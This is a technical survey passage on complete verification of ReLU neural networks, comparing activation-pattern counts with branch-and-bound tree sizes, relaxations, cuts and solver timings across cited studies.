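Yang and colleagues produced the most complete counts for verification regions by listing the patterns of all 45 collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Properties 1 and 2 share one large box, and Properties 3 and 4 each have a smaller one. They ran each task on eight processors with a five-hour limit.

| Box | Fewest patterns | Median | Most patterns | Time for all 45 networks |
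|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties 1 and 2 | 39,810 | 341,409 | 1,295,596 | 8.7 hours |
| Property 3 | 88 | 1,305 | 70,631 | 8.5 minutes |
| Property 4 | 157 | 1,462 | 19,143 | 4.9 minutes |

Even the largest count is far below the 2 × 10^90 conceivable patterns, and about 15,000 times smaller than the 2 × 10^10 that a single layer of 300 neurons would produce over the whole input space. In the Property 3 box, one network has 800 times as many patterns as another with the same architecture.

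Two independent methods support these numbers. NNV's star sets gave the same count as the face lattices for every network that both methods finished on Properties 1 and 3, and for 44 of the 45 networks on Property 4. For the remaining network, the face-lattice entry repeats the number from the line above, so it is probably a misprint.

Yang and colleagues do not report the number of unstable neurons, but R puts limits on it. Since R is at most 2^n, the network with 1,295,596 patterns has at least 21 unstable neurons. If they were all in the first layer, there would be at least 45, because 44 hyperplanes cut a five-dimensional space into at most 1,235,994 pieces. The network with 88 patterns has at least seven truly unstable neurons. If no two neurons share a stretch of boundary, it has at most 87, because each one adds at least one pattern. In that case, at least 213 of its 300 neurons never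 change state in the Property 3 box.

As expected, running time was roughly proportional to R. On the large box, the face-lattice method took between 1.7 and 2.3 milliseconds per pattern on every network, although the pattern counts differ by a factor of 33. NNV took between 91 and 111 milliseconds per pattern. At that rate, it can list about 180,000 patterns in five hours. It finished the 14 networks with at most 154,449 patterns and timed out on the other 31, which have at least 181,291 each.

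Listing every pattern takes the same time whether a property is easy or hard to verify. ReluVal, a verifier that splits the input box and bounds each part, proved Property 1 for all 45 networks in 467 seconds, 67 times faster than the face-lattice method, but needed 28,019 seconds for Property 2. The face-lattice method had already listed every pattern in that box, so it checked Property 2 in another 255 seconds. It also located every violation. In one network with 45,606 patterns, the inputs that violate Property 2 form 104 polytopes.

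A walk takes far less time if it finds a counterexample early. Xu and colleagues ran theirs on Properties 2, 3 and 4. For Properties 3 and 4, it found a counterexample in the first region of each violating network. For Property 2, it found one within 10,000 regions for most of the violating networks, whose complete lists mostly run to hundreds of thousands of regions.

### Other small networks, and images

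A network with many more neurons does not necessarily have more patterns. Yang and colleagues also tested networks with three inputs that represent a control system running for several time steps. One has nine layers and 1,427 neurons, and another has 14 layers and 2,292 neurons, yet both have 25,312 patterns in their input boxes. A third, with 3,057 neurons, has 462,833 patterns, while a fourth, with 3,822 neurons, has only 236,062. Extra neurons still add computing time even if they add no patterns. The face-lattice method took 449 seconds for the first network and 837 seconds for the second. NNV took about the same time for both and did not finish the other two within ten hours.

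Vincent and Schwager obtained one of the longest lists for a system that uses images. They combined a model that generates runway images, a network that steers an aircraft and a model of the aircraft's motion into one ReLU network. Because the images are internal to this network, its only inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, and the verification region has two dimensions. The network has 93,298 regions within the chosen range of inputs. Listing them took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per region, compared with about 0.03 seconds for the collision-avoidance networks, although they ran the two computations on different machines.

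There is much less evidence for boxes around actual images. Xu and colleagues walked through boxes around 50 MNIST images, using a classifier with 784 inputs, layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and no robust training. When each pixel could change by up to 0.01, the predicted class stayed the same throughout the box for 39 images. For these images, the walk visited every region in the box, so it listed all realized patterns. The number of regions varied widely between images. For the other 11 images, the walk stopped at the first counterexample, so its count is only a lower bound on R.

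With a limit of 0.05, many boxes had a counterexample in the same region as the original image, so the walk ended immediately. In others, it passed through more than 10,000 regions before finding a counterexample. Xu and colleagues do not give n for either limit. With 60 neurons and 784 inputs, the general bound on R is no better than 2^60, so the complete lists at 0.01 suggest that few neurons were unstable there or that few of their boundaries crossed inside the box.

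Enumeration becomes impractical soon after that. At two milliseconds per pattern, the face-lattice method lists about nine million patterns in five hours, slightly more than 2^23. If 24 unstable neurons can switch independently in an image box, R is already too large to enumerate in that time. The optimization-based methods that can handle 784 inputs are slower.

### How hard listing and counting can get

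A bound on R also bounds the time needed to list every pattern. If each of L layers has at most u unstable neurons, the earlier bound on R for deep networks grows at most like u^(dL) when L and the number of inputs d are fixed. Linear programs take polynomial time, so verification by listing is then polynomial in the width of the network.

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, prove a polynomial bound of this kind for networks with a single hidden layer and for two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minimums of affine functions. The bound is polynomial in the number of neurons when everything else about the problem, including the number of inputs, is fixed.

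The condition is strict because the input dimension d is in the exponent. Doubling the number of neurons in a wide one-layer network multiplies the number of patterns by about 32 with five inputs and by about a million with 20. Depth also has to stay fixed, because the folding network with one input and L folds has 2^L patterns.

A better algorithm probably cannot remove d from the exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive output anywhere is W[1]-hard with respect to d. Under a standard assumption, this rules out a running time whose exponent is the same for every d. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, the paper also shows that simple enumeration is essentially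 optimal in the worst case. A particular trained network may be much easier.

Counting the patterns without listing them is also hard in general. Suppose a fast program could compute R for any network and box. To check whether f > 0 throughout X, we could count the patterns, add a neuron with pre-activation −f after the last layer, and count again. If f is positive everywhere, the new neuron is always off and the count stays the same. If f is positive at some inputs and negative at others, the new neuron's boundary passes through X and splits at least one region, so the count rises. (The boundary could coincide with existing ones, but a tiny shift of f prevents this.) If f is negative everywhere, the count also stays the same, but evaluating f at any one input distinguishes this case from the first. Two counts and one evaluation would therefore solve an NP-complete problem.

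Stargalla and colleagues prove stronger results. Counting regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the number is hard. A verifier therefore cannot generally find out in advance whether R is small enough to list every pattern.

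## Impossible patterns that a verifier still has to search

A branch-and-bound verifier fixes neurons one at a time instead of listing the realized patterns. It evaluates each case with a relaxation, which may allow solutions that no input produces. The search can therefore go through far more than R cases, most of which contain no input.

### Neurons that only look unstable

Falsely unstable neurons are one source of such cases. Splitting one gives a case that contains every input and a case that contains none. If a verifier splits k of them before anything else, it may create 2^k cases, only one of which contains any inputs. These neurons increase n by k but don't change R.

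Sometimes the bounds are loose only because the arithmetic is crude. The neuron 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) looked unstable under interval arithmetic, but triangle relaxations were enough to show that it is always on. Other neurons defeat the triangles as well. With x between −1 and 1, consider

z = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x.

The two ReLU outputs always differ by x, so z is 0.25 at every input. The triangles bound the two outputs separately, so at x = 0 each output can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and z can be anything from −0.25 to 0.75. A linear program therefore classifies the neuron as unstable. Finding the true value takes an exact test or a split on one of the two ReLUs.

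Training can reduce the number of neurons that a verifier labels unstable. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, a training penalty lowered the average number of these neurons from 290.5 to 105.4 on MNIST with ε = 0.1, and test accuracy fell by 0.26%. Some of the neurons may have been labeled unstable when they were actually stable, so the penalty may have constrained them unnecessarily.

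### A network with 62 unstable neurons and 22 patterns

A small made-up network shows how much work the false cases can cause. It has one input x between −1 and 1. Start with the output

f = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + x,

which equals 0.25 everywhere, so the property f > 0 holds. The triangles allow ReLU(x) to be 0.5 and ReLU(−x) to be 0 at x = 0, and the relaxed minimum is −0.25.

Now choose 20 different nonzero numbers s₁, …, s₂₀ within 0.1 of zero, and add 20 second-layer neurons with pre-activations

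zⱼ = 0.25 + ReLU(x − sⱼ) − ReLU(sⱼ − x) − (x − sⱼ).

Each zⱼ is also 0.25 at every input. The network adds 0.001 × ReLU(zⱼ) to f for every j, which raises f to 0.255. (Always-on neurons can carry x and the first-layer outputs to the later layers.)

The verifier's bounds leave 62 neurons unstable: ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the 40 neurons that compare x with some sⱼ, and the 20 neurons zⱼ. The zⱼ are falsely unstable, because the triangle relaxations allow values from −0.25 + sⱼ²/2 to 0.75 − sⱼ²/2. The other 42 neurons switch only at 0 and at the 20 numbers sⱼ. These 21 points cut the interval into 22 pieces, so R = 22, whereas the 62 unstable neurons have 2^62 ≈ 4.6 × 10^18 combinations of on and off states.

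Suppose the verifier keeps the bounds that it computed at the root of the tree. If it splits ReLU(x) first, the proof takes two leaves:

- With ReLU(x) on, its output is x, so f is at least 0.25 + ReLU(−x), which is at least 0.25.
- With ReLU(x) off, f is at least 0.25 + ReLU(−x) + x. The triangle requires ReLU(−x) ≥ −x, so f is again at least 0.25.

If the verifier splits the zⱼ first, the relaxed minimum stays at −0.25. At x = 0 the triangles let every zⱼ be zero, which satisfies both the on case and the off case and adds nothing to f. After 20 rounds of splitting, 2^20 = 1,048,576 cases are open, and only the one with every zⱼ on contains any input. The verifier must then split ReLU(x) in each of them, which gives 2,097,152 leaves. Counting the intermediate cases, it solves 4,194,303 linear programs instead of three. At a thousand programs per second, that takes about 70 minutes.

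This search is not limited to the 22 realized patterns. All but two of the leaves contain no input, but the verifier does not detect that they are empty and closes each one because its bound is positive. The split order is deliberately bad, since the zⱼ hardly affect f and a reasonable rule would split on ReLU(x) first. In a real network, the best split is rarely this obvious.

*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) defines an error measure that shows how far these open cases are from real inputs. For a neuron with pre-activation z and relaxed output h, the error is the smaller of h − z and h, which is zero exactly when h = ReLU(z). For zⱼ to be zero or less, the relaxed value of ReLU(sⱼ − x) must be at least 0.25 too high, so the case with all 20 zⱼ off has a total error of at least 5, yet the relaxation still accepts it. The paper's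 method searches the relaxed solutions for one with zero total error, which would be a real counterexample. An empty case has none, so the search uses up its budget and the verifier has to split again.

### Recomputing bounds inside a case

The 2^20 cases stay open only because the verifier keeps the bounds from the root. Suppose it splits zⱼ and then uses the off case to narrow the range of x. If x lies between two limits at distances A below and B above sⱼ, the smallest value of zⱼ that the triangles allow is

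0.25 − AB/(A + B),

which occurs at x = sⱼ. Take sⱼ = 0.1, so that A = 1.1 and B = 0.9 at the root and the smallest value is −0.245.

1. The verifier adds the constraint zⱼ ≤ 0 and finds the smallest and largest x that the linear program still allows. They are about −0.444 and 0.545.
2. It recomputes the first-layer bounds on this shorter interval. Now A is about 0.544 and B about 0.445, and the triangles are smaller.
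3. It recomputes the lower bound on zⱼ and gets 0.005. This contradicts zⱼ ≤ 0, so the case is empty.

The new lower bound is sⱼ²/2, which is positive because sⱼ is not zero. When sⱼ is close to zero, the bound is only slightly positive, so a solver that tolerates small violations may need another round, which shrinks the interval much further.

With this tightening, the verifier closes every off case as soon as it appears. Splitting all the zⱼ first then gives 20 empty leaves and one open case, and splitting ReLU(x) closes that case with two more leaves. The tree has 22 leaves instead of two million. R is also 22, but only by coincidence, since 20 of these leaves contain no realized pattern. The tightening cannot be done once at the root, because no constraint there excludes any x between −1 and 1.

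Narrowing the input ranges works here because there is only one input. In the 64-input Hadamard layer with t = 32, fixing a neuron on requires hᵢ · x > 32. Any one input can still take any value from −1 to 1, because the other 63 can contribute up to 63, so the input ranges don't narrow. But the constraint forces every other neuron in the layer off. To use that fact, a verifier has to keep the constraint itself, not just the input ranges.

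### Split constraints in linear programs and in bound propagation

A linear program can include each split as one more inequality, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. If no input satisfies the inequalities of the first-layer splits, the program has no solution and the verifier can discard the case. If no input satisfies a set of splits that includes later layers, the program may still have a solution, because it represents those neurons only through relaxations of the earlier ones, as with the zⱼ.

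The fastest verifiers use *bound propagation* instead of solving linear programs. It bounds each unstable ReLU by a line above and a line below, then substitutes backwards through the layers until f has a lower bound that is affine in the input. The minimum of that bound over a box is easy to compute, and graphics processors can handle many cases at once. But *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the plain method ignores the split constraints, so it fails to detect many empty cases.

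The two-neuron square shows the problem. With P on and Q off, the output f = ReLU(q) − ReLU(p) + 0.5 becomes

0.5 − p = 2.5 − x₁ − 4x₂,

and its minimum over the square is −2.5, at the corner (1, 1). No input in the square has P on and Q off, but the plain method doesn't use that fact. Both neurons are already fixed, so there is nothing left to split, and the verifier is stuck with a negative bound for an empty case. Without a separate and expensive check, it can no longer guarantee an answer.

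Beta-CROWN adds the constraints with multipliers. For each neuron fixed on, it subtracts β times the pre-activation from the bound, and for each neuron fixed off, it adds β times the pre-activation, with β ≥ 0. For inputs that satisfy the splits, these terms are zero or negative, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In the example, using the same β for both neurons gives

0.5 − p + β(q − p) = 2.5 − x₁ − 4x₂ + β(4 − 2x₁).

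Its minimum over the square is −2.5 + 2β. At β = 2 the bound is 1.5, so the verifier can close the case. Since the case is empty, the bound grows without limit as β increases. Beta-CROWN finds good multipliers with a few steps of gradient ascent. Any β ≥ 0 gives a correct bound, so it can safely stop early.

The same multipliers can prove that a case is empty. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses Farkas' lemma, a classical result that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them is a contradiction. For P on and Q off, adding −p ≤ 0, q ≤ 0 and twice x₁ ≤ 1 gives q − p + 2x₁ ≤ 2. The left side always equals 4, so the case is empty. Anyone can check this sum without trusting the verifier. Such a proof needs at most one more inequality than there are variables, so at most three here.

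Wang and colleagues report that branch-and-bound was up to a thousand times faster with Beta-CROWN than with linear programs on a common set of problems from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Much of that gain comes from running on graphics processors. Beta-CROWN can also improve the bounds of neurons inside the network along with the bound on f, while the usual linear-programming verifiers keep the neuron bounds fixed.

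This doesn't help with the 62-neuron example if the verifier splits the zⱼ first. The propagation for a neuron starts at that neuron and runs backwards, so it uses only splits in the same or earlier layers. A split on zⱼ therefore doesn't affect the bounds of the first-layer neurons that feed into it, and the 2^20 cases remain to be searched. Removing them requires passing information from the split to the input and then back to those neurons, as tightening x does.

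### Dependencies between neurons

A verifier can also look for impossible combinations before its search reaches them. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, call two unstable neurons dependent if fixing the state of one forces the state of the other. In the square example, Q off forces P off. One such rule excludes a quarter of all 2^n patterns, because it forbids one of the four combinations of two neurons and leaves the other n − 2 neurons free. Different rules can exclude some of the same patterns, so the excluded fractions can't simply be added.

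For two neurons in the same layer, the test computes the range of each pre-activation where the other is zero. In the square, q lies between 2 and 6 where p = 0, and p lies between −6 and −2 where q = 0. Since q is positive on P's boundary and p is negative on Q's boundary, P cannot be on while Q is off.

For neurons in consecutive layers, the test recomputes the later neuron's bounds with the earlier neuron off, so that its output is zero. In an example from Botoeva and colleagues, a second-layer neuron subtracts one first-layer output, between 0 and 1, from another, between 0 and 2. Its bounds are −1 and 2, so it is unstable. If the neuron whose output is subtracted is off, the bounds become 0 and 2, and the second-layer neuron is always on. Knowing that the earlier neuron is on gives no such rule, because its output could still be close to zero.

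In the 62-neuron network, the same-layer test removes nearly all the impossible combinations in the first layer. Rules such as "if x is above 0.05, it is also above 0.02" leave only 64 of the 2^42 patterns of the first-layer unstable neurons. The impossible patterns among these 64 come from pairs such as x − sⱼ and sⱼ − x, which are zero at the same input. The test needs a strictly positive or negative value there to exclude a pattern, so it keeps those with both neurons on or both off. It also finds nothing useful about the zⱼ if the bounds come from interval arithmetic, because switching off ReLU(sⱼ − x) raises the lower bound on zⱼ from −1.75 only to about −0.75. An exact relation between the outputs of two earlier neurons fixes the state of zⱼ, and a rule about pairs of on/off states does not capture that relation.

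Venus, the tool that Botoeva and colleagues built, repeats the analysis during the search. When some neurons have fixed states, the bounds on the others are tighter and more dependencies appear. Venus adds each dependency to a mixed-integer program as a linear constraint that takes effect only in the part of the search tree where the dependency holds.

Botoeva and colleagues measured the effect on 100 MNIST images with a radius of 0.05, using a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. These are the average times for the images that every version solved:

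| Version | Average time |
|---|---|
| Basic mixed-integer program | 38.15 s |
| With same-layer dependencies | 33.03 s |
| With next-layer dependencies | 30.06 s |
| With both | 25.81 s |

Using the dependencies cut the running time by about a third, but the verifier solved 98 of the 100 images with or without them. Botoeva and colleagues did not report the number of subproblems. The analysis itself takes time, and adding too many constraints slows the solver. The best results came from running the analysis in roughly one of every 4,000 to 7,000 solver callbacks, the points at which the solver lets outside code run. For the collision-avoidance networks, they turned the analysis off and relied on splitting the input box.

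Kouvaros and Lomuscio's follow-up paper, *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Dependency-Based Branching*, uses dependencies between neurons to choose splits, so that fixing one neuron also fixes others. It reports a 145% performance gain over the best complete verifiers of the time on fully connected networks from the first verification competition.

### Learning from cases that are already closed

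A verifier can also record the cases it closes. If it closes the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off, then no counterexample has both off, whatever the states of the other neurons. Some inputs may still produce this combination, but f is positive at all of them. The recorded cases can therefore exclude realized patterns as well as impossible ones.

The record is of little use in the tree that produced it. Every other case there differs from the closed one in the state of at least one split neuron, so the record doesn't rule it out. To benefit from the record, the verifier has to use it in a different tree or shorten it to fewer neurons.

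*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses combinations of neuron states ruled out in one proof's search tree in the trees of later proofs. Many tasks require a series of similar proofs about one network, such as a search for the largest ε at which a classifier's label cannot change. If no counterexample with a given combination of states exists in a box, none exists in any smaller box inside it. The verifier therefore stores these combinations, called conflicts, and passes them to later proofs over smaller regions. A solver for logical formulas checks every new case against them and either closes the case or derives the state of another neuron, for example that neuron 3 must be on because neuron 1 is off.

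Elsaleh and colleagues added this to the verifier Marabou and tested it on three tasks. The last column gives the average number of times per task that a stored conflict closed a case or fixed a neuron.

| Task | Without stored conflicts | With stored conflicts | Stored conflicts per task | Uses per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe ε, MNIST | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
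| Proofs that split the input region, spacecraft docking | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Smallest set of pixels that fixes a traffic-sign label | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The first task had 1,000 images and the second had 491 proofs. Reusing conflicts only a few times per task nearly halved the time in the second task. This is plausible if the reuse comes early, since a conflict that closes a case near the root removes everything below it. In the third task, the pixel sets shrank sooner but the final result barely improved. That task also had fewer conflicts to reuse, because each proof can take them from only some of the earlier proofs. The comparison included only the 70 of the third task's 1,000 images that produced reusable conflicts.

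Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn a closed case into a linear inequality. Let δᵢ be 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. If the case with neurons 1 and 3 both off is closed, then

δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1

holds for every possible counterexample. In general, the sum of δ over the neurons fixed on, minus the sum over the neurons fixed off, is at most the number fixed on minus one. Such an inequality is called a *cut*. In a relaxation δ can take fractional values, so a cut can improve the bound of a case in which the verifier has not yet split any of its neurons. A stored conflict has no effect until the states of all but one of its neurons are known.

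Their method, BICCOS, shortens the cuts, because a cut with fewer neurons excludes more. It drops the splits that contributed least to the bound and recomputes the bound. If the case still closes, the remaining splits give a stronger cut. In their experiments, BICCOS does this once per case, only in the first 40 rounds of the search, and drops up to half of the splits.

In the 62-neuron network, a leaf that fixes all the zⱼ and then has ReLU(x) on closes because of ReLU(x) alone. If the verifier dropped every zⱼ from the list, the cut would be δ ≤ 0 for ReLU(x). This cut forces ReLU(x) off in every other open case, where f is then at least 0.25, so all of them close at once. But the verifier must reach such a leaf before it can make the cut. BICCOS prefers cases with few splits because they give short cuts, and in this order it would open all 2^20 cases before the first one closed. Another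 step in BICCOS would prevent this. Before the main search, it grows several shallow trees with different first splits, and a cut from one tree applies in all the others. A tree that starts with ReLU(x) would settle the example immediately.

Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with Beta-CROWN on seven image classifiers. The table shows the basic version of BICCOS, which uses cuts from closed cases but not the extra trees. Adv and Mix are two kinds of robust training, and the counts of visited cases are averaged over the problems that needed splitting.

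| Network | Cases visited, Beta-CROWN | Cases visited, BICCOS | Images proved, Beta-CROWN | Images proved, BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A-Adv | 3,145 | 3,331 | 71.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR A-Adv | 63,810 | 18,614 | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR A-Adv-4 | 14,874 | 7,836 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR A-Mix | 24,966 | 11,832 | 42.5% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 26,609 | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR B-Adv | 18,106 | 9,804 | 47.5% | 52.0% |
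| CIFAR B-Adv-4 | 20,987 | 7,546 | 56.0% | 60.0% |

On five of the seven networks, the cuts reduced the number of cases by 46% to 71%. For the CIFAR A-Adv network, an average of 169 cuts removed about 45,000 cases. The full version, which can also use the extra trees and cuts from a mixed-integer solver, visited 9,903 cases on that network, less than a sixth as many as Beta-CROWN. Zhou and colleagues did not count how many of the removed cases were empty, so the figures combine impossible patterns with realized ones that needed fewer splits.

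On the A-Mix-4 network, the count rose 17-fold. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cuts help less on some problems. Another likely reason is that the averages seem to cover only the problems each version proved. BICCOS proved the property for 55% of the images there and Beta-CROWN for 51%, and the additional proofs probably need the largest trees.

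## How pattern counts relate to the size of a branch-and-bound tree

A program that lists patterns layer by layer builds a branch-and-bound tree. Each cut splits one case in two along a neuron's boundary, and the R pieces at the end are the leaves. Most verifiers close a case as soon as a relaxation proves the property there, which can leave far fewer than R leaves. They also split neurons in an order set by a scoring rule instead of layer by layer, which can produce far more than R leaves.

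### A tree with at most R leaves always exists

If f > 0 everywhere in X, a verifier can prove it with at most R leaves by splitting neurons in the same way as the layer-by-layer listing. It splits a case only when exact tests show that the next neuron takes both signs in it. On each of the R final pieces, a linear program finds the exact minimum of f, which is positive, so every case closes. The proof has fewer than R leaves if a relaxation closes some cases before they are fully split.

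Many verifiers split first and test afterwards, which also produces cases that contain no input. If the verifier detects and discards these cases, it splits only cases that contain inputs. Each depth of the tree has at most R such cases, since no two of them share a realized pattern, and splits can happen at no more than n depths, so there are at most nR splits. A binary tree has one more leaf than it has splits, so the tree has at most nR + 1 leaves, which is never more than (n + 1)R.

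Yang and colleagues found only 88 patterns in the Property 3 box for one of the collision-avoidance networks. Even if a verifier's bounds left all 300 neurons unstable, a tree of this kind would have at most 26,401 leaves.

A verifier that recognized every empty case would produce at most nR + 1 leaves, whatever the order of its splits. Layer order matters because it makes empty cases easy to recognize. If the verifier fixes a neuron in a late layer when some neurons in earlier layers are not yet fixed, deciding whether any input fits the case is as hard as the verification problem. A relaxation may then miss that a case is empty, which is how the 62-neuron network, with only 22 patterns, could reach more than two million leaves. Splitting in layer order with exact tests for emptiness would produce at most 22.

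R therefore bounds the size of the best tree, but a particular solver's tree can exceed R by any factor. Scoring rules usually compare unstable neurons across all layers, so verifiers that use them don't have the guarantee. Splitting in layer order keeps the guarantee but may split many first-layer neurons that barely affect f. The guarantee is also of no practical use when R is astronomically large, as it may be for an image box.

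### No number of patterns forces a large tree

A branch-and-bound tree can have a single leaf whatever R is. Adding a constant to the network's output changes no neuron's state, so n and R stay the same. But if the relaxed minimum over X is −3, adding 4 to the output raises it to 1, and the verifier finishes without a split. For example, the 64-neuron Hadamard layer with t = 0 has 2^64 patterns, but if f is 0.1 plus the sum of the 64 ReLU outputs, the relaxation proves f > 0 without a split because it keeps every ReLU output nonnegative.

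The added constant changes the *margin*, which is the smallest value of f over X. A case closes when the relaxation's error is smaller than the margin in that case. For a neuron with bounds l and u, the triangle relaxation's error is largest at z = 0, where it allows an output of −lu/(u − l) although the true output is zero. With l = −1 and u = 1, this output is 0.5. Splitting the neuron removes this error.

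A made-up network shows how the margin decides the number of patterns that one leaf covers. It has 20 inputs between −1 and 1 and 40 neurons, which compute ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) for each input. Its output is

f = c + the sum over i of [xᵢ − ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)].

Each bracket is zero at every input, so f equals c, and c is the margin. All 40 neurons are truly unstable. The sign of xᵢ decides the states of both neurons in pair i, so R = 2^20.

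The triangle relaxation allows each bracket to be as low as −0.5, at xᵢ = 0, so the relaxed minimum before any split is c − 10. If the verifier splits one neuron of a pair and recomputes the bounds of the other, both neurons have fixed states and the bracket is exactly zero. A case with m unsplit pairs therefore has the bound c − m/2, and the verifier can close it once m is less than 2c. Each leaf covers the 2^m patterns of its unsplit pairs.

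| Margin c | Unsplit pairs in a leaf | Leaves | Patterns covered by each leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 262,144 | 4 |
| 2.75 | 5 | 32,768 | 32 |
| 5.25 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 10.25 | 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The weights, the box, n and R are the same in every row. No split order gives a smaller tree, because each split raises the bound by at most 0.5.

The same reasoning gives a general lower bound on tree size. Suppose the first relaxed minimum is −B and no split raises the bound by more than e in either case. Then every leaf is at least B/e splits deep, so the tree has at least 2^(B/e) leaves. This lower bound depends on the relaxation and the margin, but not directly on n or R.

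A better relaxation can therefore shrink the tree without changing the network. In the example, the two outputs of a pair always differ by xᵢ. If the relaxation includes that equation, every bracket is zero at the root, so the root closes for any positive c.

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, added constraints of this kind, which link several neurons at once, to a bound-propagation verifier. They tested it on two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different amounts of regularization, using 100 images and a radius of 1/255. With the new constraints, the verifier needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer cases to reach the same lower bound on f, although R was the same with and without them.

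The gain in finished proofs was much smaller. On the weakly regularized network, with the same branching rule, the constraints raised the number of proved images from 42 to 47 and cut the average time from 247 to 213 seconds. Each bound takes longer to compute with the extra constraints, and the images that time out in both versions dominate the average.

Triangle-style bounds without any splitting proved 30 images for the weakly regularized network and 58 for the strongly regularized one. The best version with branching proved 55 and 67, so more than half of all the proved images could have a tree with a single leaf.

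### One box, two properties

The collision-avoidance networks are a natural test of the margin's role because Properties 1 and 2 apply to the same input box, so for any one network R is the same for both. Property 1 is easy because it only requires one output to stay below 1,500, and on network 1-1 that output never reaches 1. Property 2 compares the outputs with one another.

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, timed several verifiers on both. Their own program lists every pattern layer by layer, like NNV, but much faster. Neurify, the successor of ReluVal, splits the input box and stops wherever a relaxation proves the property. Six of the 45 networks satisfy both properties. These are their times in seconds, with a limit of 600:

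| Network | Listing, Property 1 | Listing, Property 2 | Neurify, Property 1 | Neurify, Property 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1-7 | 17 | 17 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 1-8 | 27 | 27 | 0.1 | 23 |
| 1-9 | 29 | 29 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 3-3 | 84 | 83 | 1 | over 600 |
| 4-2 | 124 | 125 | 3 | over 600 |

The listing times are nearly identical for the two properties because R is the same. Neurify's times differ between the properties by a factor of six on the easiest network and by more than 200 on several others. The margin can explain this difference, but the number of patterns cannot because it is the same for both properties.

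On a hard property, listing every pattern can be faster than stopping early. Network 4-2 has 484,555 patterns in this box, and listing them all took about two minutes. Network 3-3 has 338,600 patterns in the box for Property 9, which applies only to that network. Listing them took 88 seconds, while Neurify took 393 seconds. ERAN, a verifier that combines relaxations with mixed-integer programs, took 318 seconds after splitting the input box into 6,300 parts that its developers had chosen in advance. On the easier Properties 5, 6 and 10, Neurify was as fast as listing or much faster.

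Bak and colleagues also tried a single relaxation of the whole network with no splits. It proved 68 of the 180 instances of Properties 1 to 4, so the branch-and-bound tree for each of those 68 has one leaf. The listing was also fast on all 68. The largest difference was on Property 3 for network 3-3, where the listing took 3.1 seconds and the relaxation took 1.2.

Instances with few patterns were often also the ones that needed no split. We would expect this even if the number of patterns, R, had no direct effect on the tree. Shrinking the box reduces the number of neuron boundaries that cross it, which can lower R. It also narrows every neuron's range, which tightens the triangle relaxations and can reduce the number of splits needed.

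Bak and colleagues report only running times for the other verifiers, not case counts. No study discussed in this section reports both R and the number of leaves for the same instances. The closest measurements compare R with solver time.

### Pattern counts and solver time on the same networks

Plate and colleagues trained 1,080 networks with two inputs to imitate three standard test functions. For each network, they listed every activation region in the input square, then found the smallest output with Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver that uses branch-and-bound and splits on neuron states.

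The table shows the effects of various changes to the networks or their bounds. The region and time columns give the geometric mean of the ratios to the same network without the change, and the middle column gives the change in the share of stable neurons.

| Change | Regions | Stable neurons, percentage points | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter bounds from linear programs | 1.00 | +5.5 | 0.57 |
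| Rescaled weights, same function | 1.00 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Rescaled weights and tighter bounds | 1.00 | +7.2 | 0.47 |
| Training penalty on weights, 10⁻⁶ | 1.09 | +14.6 | 0.21 |
| Training penalty on weights, 10⁻³ | 0.28 | +37.9 | 0.03 |
| Training with 10% dropout | 4.10 | −20.4 | 5.8 |

The first three changes do not change the function or its regions, yet two of them cut solver time roughly in half. The weak weight penalty produced networks with slightly more regions, but Gurobi solved them in about a fifth of the time. The number of regions alone therefore does not determine solver time.

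In the last two rows, the number of regions and the solving time rise or fall together. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, quadrupled the number of regions and made the solver almost six times slower. But it also lowered the share of stable neurons by 20 percentage points and made the bounds about 13 times wider, so we can't tell from these data how much of the slowdown comes from the extra regions. The strong penalty reduced both regions and time, but we can't separate the causes there either, because it also increased the share of stable neurons and tightened the bounds. It also made some of the networks noticeably less accurate.

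The time ratios include only networks that Gurobi solved within 300 seconds both with and without the change. It solved 151 of the 360 networks without a weight penalty and 349 with the strongest penalty. The comparison therefore leaves out about 200 networks on which the penalty probably helped most.

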